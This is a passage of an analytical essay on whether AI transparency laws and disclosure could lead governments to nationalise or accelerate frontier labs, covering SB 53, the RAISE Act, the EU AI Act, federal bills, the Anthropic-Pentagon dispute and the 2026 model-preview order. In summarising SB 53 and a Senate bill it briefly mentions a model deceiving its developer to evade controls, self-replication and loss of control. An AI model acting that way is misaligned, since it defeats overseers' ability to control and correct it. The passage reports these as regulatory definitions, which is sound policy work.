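A commenter objected that American companies don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Test scores, outside access and employees' remarks could show competitors which line of research works and help them raise money. Outside access might also let competitors copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry already mostly know what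 is going on, but the public needs a credible source before it will act. The first commenter added that sharing secrets could also reduce investment, because a discovery is worth less to a company that can't keep it secret, but didn't put much trust in this kind of reasoning.

The claim that rivals are already doing all they can is too strong. Stalin knew about the American bomb during the war, but the Soviet programme stayed small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led him to give it the highest priority. The war had limited what the Soviet Union could spend, so its end may also have contributed. Eisenhower also moved faster after Sputnik, although American officials had already known that a Soviet satellite was possible. A public demonstration can make a government try harder even when its experts have already reported the facts.

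The claim is more convincing for labs, which compete for the same chips, staff and customers. But a lab can only race as fast as its funding allows, and investors may provide more money after news of a breakthrough.

It also doesn't answer the worry about nationalisation. Unlike a rival lab that is already working as fast as it can, the US government has money and legal powers that it has not yet used to build AGI, and disclosure might lead it to use them. To answer that worry, Kokotajlo has to rely on the separate claim that the White House will know anyway. If that is right, publishing the same facts would tell everyone else a great deal that the president mostly knew already.

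### Telling officials or telling everyone

Government-only disclosure and public disclosure could therefore have opposite effects. A confidential report informs the people who could take over a lab, but not the members of Congress, judges, journalists and competitors who might object. Greenblatt's remark under Stein-Perlman's post, about labs being merged into a national programme, concerned requirements to inform one part of the government. Greenblatt treated public discussion separately, as a risk to a lab's reputation.

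If Northgate files only a confidential report, its quarrel with the defence ministry can stay private. If the test results are public, Northgate can appeal to its customers, its competitors can see that they may be next, and a legislator can ask the ministry what it wants the model for. But some people who read the results may be frightened enough to demand a takeover.

Some invented figures show how much depends on their reaction. Suppose that without any rule, the president has a 70 percent chance of learning about such a model, and that a president who knows when the public does not has a 4 percent chance of starting a takeover that speeds up AI. The overall risk is then 2.8 percent. Either kind of rule would ensure that the president knows.

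| Rule | Effect on the public | Risk of an accelerating takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | The public doesn't know | 2.8% |
| Government-only disclosure | The public doesn't know | 4% |
| Public disclosure | Critics halve the chance that the president acts | 2% |
| Public disclosure | Public alarm makes the president half as likely again to act | 6% |

Which of the last two rows is more realistic probably depends on the kind of takeover. Publicity would mostly hinder a president using existing powers, but it could help pass a new law. Legislators responding to a frightened public might also want the state to slow AI down, whereas a ministry that reads about a hacking tool is more likely to want a better one. Public disclosure therefore seems less likely to lead to the particular outcome people fear, a state programme that develops AI faster, though it might make some other form of state control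 more likely.

Labs also have options between telling one office and telling everyone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs report safety-critical information to recipients in government, industry and civil society. If a rival lab and an independent research group have the same report as the ministry, the ministry can't easily act on it unnoticed, and the lab need not publish the details.

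The timing of a public reporting duty also matters. A reader of the Transformer article commented that safe disclosure would get harder as soft nationalisation increased. This happens in *AI 2027*, where new security clearances lead OpenBrain to sideline or dismiss staff who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. If state control tends to close off information, the duty has to be in place before the state gets deeply involved, when the danger looks least urgent.

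Labs have also adopted the argument about power. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that public rules with "meaningful transparency" should reduce the concentration of power. In the same passage, it called such rules essential to American leadership, because people and governments won't adopt AI they don't trust. This is close to Ball's warning about a lab that supports regulation and describes its work as part of a national effort.

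### "AI 2040" and publishing nearly all research

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040", a scenario that includes Plan A, a plan for avoiding the disasters in the group's earlier story. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI together and limit how fast it improves, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. Each must be able to check what the other is doing, and the plan compares four ways of arranging this.

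| Option | What outsiders would see | Estimated share of new methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with some details removed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research to see | None, because there are no new methods |

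The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. In 2024 Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted labs to reveal what their models could do but not how they had achieved it. Under total research transparency, labs would reveal both but still keep the model weights, much of the training data and some technical settings secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments there.

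To protect the weights, the data centres would send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and everyone could see what had left. The stolen model in "AI 2027" is about three terabytes. Copying it at that speed would take 35 days, even if a thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed.

The plan accepts that methods would leak to secret projects. It calls the percentages very rough and says that its writers are not security experts. It argues that protecting methods from a determined state is extremely hard, since a researcher can memorise an idea and leave with it. Its main defence is the limits on progress, which would leave fewer new methods to steal. Its writers are more worried that governments will regulate badly because only a few officials and the labs' own staff can see the evidence.

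Publishing methods would also weaken one reason to race. A lab that immediately shares every discovery gains little from being first. Filtered transparency would not have this effect, because each lab could still profit from its secrets.

Without the agreement to limit progress, the same openness could be dangerous, because a lab that published its methods during a race would help every competitor, much as the Smyth Report helped Soviet engineers. So "AI 2040" does not argue for making labs publish their methods under present conditions, and someone could support the 2024 proposals while rejecting "AI 2040".

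Total transparency would make a secret state programme very hard to run in the data centres it covered, because the public could watch the government's work as well as the labs'. Companies would still own and operate the data centres, under American and Chinese auditors. But governments would first have to force some of the world's most valuable companies to disclose their trade secrets, and the United States would have to give up part of its lead over China. The plan anticipates opposition from the leading labs and much of the executive branch.

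Labs were far from this kind of openness even in less ambitious arrangements. Earlier in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned several labs for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. It had to tie each question to that risk in advance, so it could not simply ask a lab to describe how it trained its models. The labs could remove anything from the published version, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the answers.

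## 2025 and 2026: what the transparency laws require and who reads the reports

The transparency rules that legislators have passed require much less openness than "AI 2040" proposes. In December 2026 the most important were a California law, a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. None requires labs to publish their training methods. The rules differ more in what officials learn privately and with whom they may share it.

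### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. Most duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

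A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside testers. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Labs may remove trade secrets and details that would harm national security, but they generally have to say what kind of information they removed and why.

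Developers send private reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. A large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

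Northgate would have had no incident to report, because finding out in testing that a model can break into a company network is not an incident under SB 53. An incident means that a catastrophic risk has caused harm, that theft of the weights or loss of control has killed or injured someone, or that a model has deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The emergency office might read about the model's ability in a quarterly summary, if Northgate was using the model internally and had assessed the risk. Otherwise the state would learn of it when the public did, from the documents published at the launch in June.

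The worry at the first step therefore applies poorly to California's law. Under the law, officials mostly learn about disasters and near-disasters, whereas a defence ministry would be more interested in an ability that has not hurt anyone yet.

The law lets the emergency office or the state's attorney general send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to "the federal government", with no exception for defence or intelligence agencies. When sending reports, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a lab's cybersecurity and national security. An official could treat national security as a reason either to keep a report in California or to send it to Washington.

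The clause on sharing does not mention the quarterly summaries, and under the law only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Since a summary is the report most likely to describe a new ability, these limits protect labs more than anything else in SB 53 does. But the federal government could still use the Defense Production Act to ask a lab for the same assessment. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they give "a federal authority", which could be the Pentagon, evidence of a specific and substantial danger.

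Under a little-noticed clause near its end, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If the Pentagon hired Northgate and the contract required secrecy about a model, Northgate could argue that it no longer had to publish its risk assessments. Kokotajlo feared that state involvement would close off information, and this exception in a transparency law could allow that to happen.

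Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million, which is trivial for a company that earns billions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the allegation because the framework and the model's safety document were public.

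The law may also miss capable models because it selects them by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is a bad way to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly used far less than 10²⁶ operations. Models can also improve by spending longer on a question, which uses no extra training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead, for example on its total spending on AI research. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, but the published assessments still cover only models above the compute threshold, so a company could release a small model that was very good at hacking without publishing an assessment.

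### New York's faster reports

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. The two laws now have almost the same thresholds, definition of an incident and list of documents that labs must publish.

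The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts when a lab determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A lab might therefore have to report before it understands what went wrong, and that first report could easily alarm readers more than the full story would.

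New York's reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. That office can share more than California's officials can. It may pass both incident reports and quarterly summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's officials must consider trade secrets and national security when deciding what to share, while New York's office "may consider" them. It could legally send the Pentagon a summary that California's officials would probably not share. The leading labs operate in both states, so New York's rule is the one that matters for the worry that transparency could lead to nationalisation and faster development.

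The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new vote in the legislature. A later superintendent who thought the incident definition too narrow might require labs to report dangerous abilities as well. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register every two years and, if they are privately held, name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. That list would save some work for a government already planning to buy out the owners, but it is unlikely to prompt such a plan.

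### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models and requires more detail. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before its training is finished. These duties have applied since August 2025 to models sold in the EU, wherever the provider is based, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

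All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, including providers of certain open models that are exempt from some other duties. Providers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

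A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, labs have two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Labs also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must cover the risk that the model could help with hacking.

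Northgate would therefore have had to tell European officials what it had found, though not until about June. To learn more, the Commission could demand documents or access to the model, including its source code.

The Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, in a way that protects trade secrets as well as public and national security. It does not set up a channel for the AI Office to pass information to any defence ministry. But it leaves member states' national security powers unchanged, and its confidentiality duty restricts sharing between authorities without banning it entirely.

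The following table compares the three laws on incident reports, which are the fastest kind.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed at over 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| First reader | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
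| Could defence agencies receive it? | Yes, as part of "the federal government" | Yes, as "other governmental entities" | No set route, but no complete ban |

The Commission has been able to fine labs over these duties since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot nationalise them, because the EU treaties leave the ownership of companies to the member states. If France wanted to take over Mistral, the leading European lab, the officials making that decision would not be the ones who read Mistral's model reports. The EU has in effect separated these roles for constitutional reasons, not because anyone was worried about a takeover.

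### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has opposed most state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December the president turned to an executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

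In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development altogether, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The White House's reason was that AI development crosses state lines and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". The framework also recommended that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, and that they consult the models' developers.

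People who fear transparency rules would gain little from this override, because the defence officials most likely to want a powerful model would still hear about it. The plan would end reports to an emergency office in Sacramento and deprive the public of its documents, while bringing the labs closer to the security agencies.

A federal standard could have a similar effect without overriding state law. California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule. A lab that chose this option could report only to the federal government in California's case, but New York would still require a copy.

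In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years, after which the override would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes the override as one of the most controversial parts of the debate. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft would define many of the same terms as SB 53, including "critical safety incident" and "frontier AI framework". This suggests that the draft is closer to a federal version of the state duties than to a simple repeal.

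The state laws had survived all this by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC, a privacy group, had contested every federal attempt to override them since the previous December. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order, though a court could strike one down and Congress could override it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

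### Bills that mention nationalisation

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill much closer to the worry about nationalisation. The bill, the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Department to set up a programme within 90 days to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for use if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

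The same bill would give officials detailed information that would help them if they were asked to design a takeover. On request, a lab would have to hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include its code, training data, model weights and training methods. A lab that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would test models for weaponisation, self-replication, deception and the ability to automate AI research. Within 360 days, it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for monitoring AI chips and cloud computing.

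*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), the sponsors' press release for the bill, promised "real transparency". The bill would also use the evaluation results in a study of nationalisation. This is the clearest support in any legislative text for the fear that disclosure and takeover go together.

But the bill's stated purpose for nationalisation is "preventing or managing" superintelligence, which could mean stopping it instead of speeding it up. The bill would only produce options. It would not authorise anyone to seize a lab, and under the test from the steel case, a president could not treat a request for a study as permission to do so. The two senators were also thinking about nationalisation before the department had tested any models under the programme. If the idea came from disclosure, it came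 from what labs and researchers were already telling the public.

The transfer of weights is more troubling than the phrase about nationalisation. The Energy Department has the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and some of its largest supercomputers, so it could probably run a lab's model itself. The bill limits requests to material the evaluation programme needs, but it doesn't bar other agencies from using that material later. In Northgate's case, the ministry might not have needed to take over the lab to get its hacking tool, because another part of the government would already have had a copy.

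Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar programme in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page discussion draft that she released in March 2026. The Cairo Review quotes the draft's words about "potential nationalization" and interprets them as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy. The same words appear in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so the idea seems to have come from there. The announcement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the Energy Department's tests and mentions loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries, but does not mention nationalisation.

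The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique by a technology-friendly think tank, objects to the study of nationalisation and even more to the duty to hand over weights before release. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful computer intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The think tank would leave testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models by voluntary agreement.

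Disclosure could also speed up a race without nationalisation. If a foreign government stole the weights from an American department, it would gain a leading model at once.

Congress has passed neither proposal. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which is hard to square with compulsory transfers of weights.

### States that already see a great deal

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details with the authorities. The national internet regulator had listed 346 such services by March 2025. Yet most of China's leading developers are still private companies, which suggests that seeing more does not make governments take over labs.

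One reason may be that the filings deal largely with training data and with whether a model produces forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state. A regulator could read hundreds of them without learning which model is best at breaking into networks. China's filing system is therefore a weaker test of the worry than it looks.

The other reason is that Beijing can get what it wants from a company without buying or seizing it. According to the Cairo Review, it can use data rules, cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies and the allocation of computing power. The government is also pushing state-owned companies to invest in more computing power, so it may be accelerating AI without any takeover. Even a small stake can give the state a say in how a company is run, unlike the non-voting stakes that Kalash describes. In 2021, a state-backed fund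 bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board.

There are signs that attention brings tighter control even in China. DeepSeek, a small private lab, became world-famous in January 2025 when it released a cheap and very capable model. The next month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, because officials feared they might reveal secrets or be detained. The trigger seems to have been the release of a model anyone could download, along with the rivalry with America, rather than a filing.

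The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs, unlike American ones, are deeply involved in their country's military industry. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. If the official was right, China has something close to soft nationalisation, and the lack of formal takeovers is not very reassuring.

The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

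- a lab becomes indispensable but resists guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- a war or crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- an American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's
- the state loses control of the computing power that its labs use

Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory access before expropriation. The fourth condition is the most relevant to American transparency rules, because a risk assessment published in California is available in Beijing the same day. It could persuade Chinese officials to take control of their own labs, even if officials in Washington read it and did nothing.

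The British government also learns a lot about leading AI models, through voluntary agreements with labs. Under these agreements, its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before release. It had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. The institute belongs to the science ministry, but it looks for abilities a defence official would care about, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also works with the intelligence services' cybersecurity centre and the defence ministry's research laboratory. Reports of strategic interest therefore reach people who understand them, but Britain has not tried to take over a lab.

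British governments are willing to intervene in companies and can do it quickly. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law in one day that let ministers direct the running of British Steel's Scunthorpe works, because its Chinese owner was about to close the blast furnaces. The company stayed in private hands. Ministers knew about the threat without needing a confidential report, since the owner had announced its plans and thousands of jobs were at risk.

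Britain would get much less from seizing an AI lab. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and depends on that company's chips, many of which are abroad. Britain could not seize OpenAI or Anthropic. After a takeover, it would probably lose its early access to everyone else's models and start a quarrel with its main ally, so it has a strong reason to be satisfied with testing.

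The Chinese and British cases count against the claim that a government which sees a powerful model will want to own it. They are weaker evidence about control, because China already had plenty of control before it required model filings, and Britain has little to control. The United States differs from both because the leading labs are within its legal reach, its armed forces want their models, and its officials have fewer informal ways than Beijing's to make a company cooperate. If a lab refused a request from the American government, the government would have more reason to use a formal power.

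## February to August 2026: the Pentagon dispute, withheld models and offers of public ownership

In February 2026 Anthropic, an American lab, refused its government. It was supplying its Claude models to the military, including for classified work, under contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling.

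Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software without its consent. The threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both too risky to use and too valuable to give up.

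Anthropic refused on 26 February. It wrote in a statement that fully autonomous weapons needed safeguards that did not yet exist, and that its two exceptions had not, to its knowledge, slowed the military's adoption of its models. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label on X the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company had not heard directly from the Pentagon by then.

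The formal decision followed on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and so did not affect most of them. The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

No transparency rule played a part in this. The Pentagon knew what Claude could do because its staff and contractors used it. Through that use, officials also learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which alarmed them. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the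 under secretary who wrote the case for the label, took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

The Pentagon also responded by pushing Anthropic away, which was close to the reverse of a takeover. It could do this because other leading labs were willing to sign new deals, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) noted. A government with several suppliers has little reason to seize one that refuses its terms. If the labs had already merged into one, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and using force. Consolidation may therefore make a hostile takeover more likely, as well as result from one.

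### What the courts decided

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use of it in a separate court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label that rested on the narrower law. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.

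On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label rests on a 2018 law on government purchasing security, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. As Bot Mutiny explains, the judges accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble but held that motives did not matter under this law.

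Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That seems right, because every lab retrains its models, so the majority's reasoning would apply to any of them. The ruling therefore gives the government a strong tool for soft nationalisation, but the label threatens only a lab that wants the government's business, and it gives officials no say over what the lab researches next. Anthropic told the court that it had lost billions of dollars in business, a loss more likely to have slowed its research than sped it up.

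Both cases may take years of appeals. If Lin is right about the retaliation, a lab has already suffered serious harm for speaking publicly about AI's dangers, a kind of harm that the usual worry about nationalisation leaves out. The appeals court disagreed with Lin and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation.

### A lab describes its own hacking model

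On 7 April, with the dispute still in the courts, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public, published a detailed account of its testing and briefed the government. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reported that the first users included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else had such a tool.

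This is the closest real case to Northgate's. Anthropic found that its model was very good at breaking into computers, and told officials before the public could use the model. But Anthropic did most of this by choice. California's law may have required part of what Anthropic published, though it did not require the company to brief officials or withhold the model.

Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported talks about using the model across the federal government. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

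By then the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking service, was using Mythos, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One of them said that others in the department were using the model too. So part of the Pentagon was adopting Anthropic's best model while the Pentagon's lawyers argued that the company's products endangered national security. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access but named only 12, and the agency was one of those it did not name.

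At the end of April the White House also told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. The second reason suggests that officials already saw Mythos as something the government needed, because otherwise they would have had little reason to care how many other customers Anthropic served. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new users with the government.

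In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The model could be used against networks in China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

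The first step of the worry was therefore almost exactly right. Officials learned and believed that a model could hack, and the people most interested in hacking soon wanted it. But they got it by asking. The NSA apparently even kept to Anthropic's two limits on use, which had led the rest of the Pentagon to break with the company. A voluntary supplier with its own engineers on site is more useful to a spy agency than a seized company whose engineers have left.

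There is no sign that any of this made Anthropic develop its next model sooner. It did make a government use AI for attack sooner, which some people who fear a race would consider harmful in itself. A reporting law would have changed little, since officials would have received the same facts at about the same time.

### The June order and its classified tests

After Mythos, the administration wanted to see other labs' models before release too. Trump had planned to sign an order in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14. According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop the draft at the last minute. Sacks warned that heavy rules would slow the US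 in its race with China.

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text, much of which concerns repairing government computers and sharing news of software flaws. The part on new models works as follows:

- The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
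- The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
- A lab may ask whether a model it is developing qualifies.
- If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The lab and the government then choose those partners together.

The order creates no licence and states that it may not be read as creating one. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found only two notable changes from the May draft in this part: the shorter access period and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

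Northgate's report had to go through a safety office before it reached the defence ministry. The June order removes that delay because the NSA, which hacks foreign networks, is part of the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been testing models, but the order doesn't put it in charge. Daniel Remler of CNAS called its absence from the leadership "a mystery".

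The order calls for limits on how the government may use a lab's model, but leaves officials to write them. It does not itself restrict the use of that access to safety, and its opening section lists a second aim besides security, to "cultivate" American AI capabilities. An agency that found a useful tool during a 30-day test would have no clear duty to ignore it afterwards.

James Sanders, also of CNAS, pointed out that the order covers only models that a lab plans to release to others, so a lab could avoid the tests by keeping a model for its own research. If many labs did so, the government and the public would know less about the systems most likely to speed up AI development.

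### Ball's warning

Dean Ball, who had worked with Kokotajlo on the transparency proposals of 2024, criticised the order in June 2026. By then he had drafted most of the administration's AI Action Plan, left the White House and agreed to join OpenAI. He said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that the order was setting up a future in which the government controls access to the best models and the public "doesn't really know what's happening at the frontier".

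One of Ball's two reasons for disliking this was civil liberties. He said a government that monopolised the best AI could do frightening things with it, and that he would say so whoever was president.

The other was about the quality of decisions. Ball sees a society as an information-processing system in which millions of people work out at once what a new technology means and how to respond. Open debate and legislation let a government draw on that work, while secret testing leaves the thinking to a few senior officials with many other duties. Ball guessed that about 20 people were building the new system and that 15 of them knew little about AI. He didn't blame them for improvising, and he praised the NSA's technical skill, but he wanted Congress and the public involved.

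This is an argument against a kind of disclosure in which labs would tell the government more than ever while the government told everyone else less. Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal would have announced a model's new abilities to everyone, and the June order comes close to doing the opposite. Ball was about to work for a lab with an interest in lighter controls, which is a reason for some caution, but his position on openness had changed little since before he had that job.

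When Trump signed the order, it was already unclear how voluntary the scheme would be. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that labs would remember what had happened to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their wider release in July, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter, called the preview "government-mandated". The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives had come to believe officials expected early access. Ball later argued, in an essay summarised by SmarterX, that the programme had been involuntary in practice from the start. A lab can legally refuse, but one with billions of dollars at stake may not feel free to do so.

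### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had much the same abilities as Mythos, with filters meant to block hacking and other dangerous requests. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

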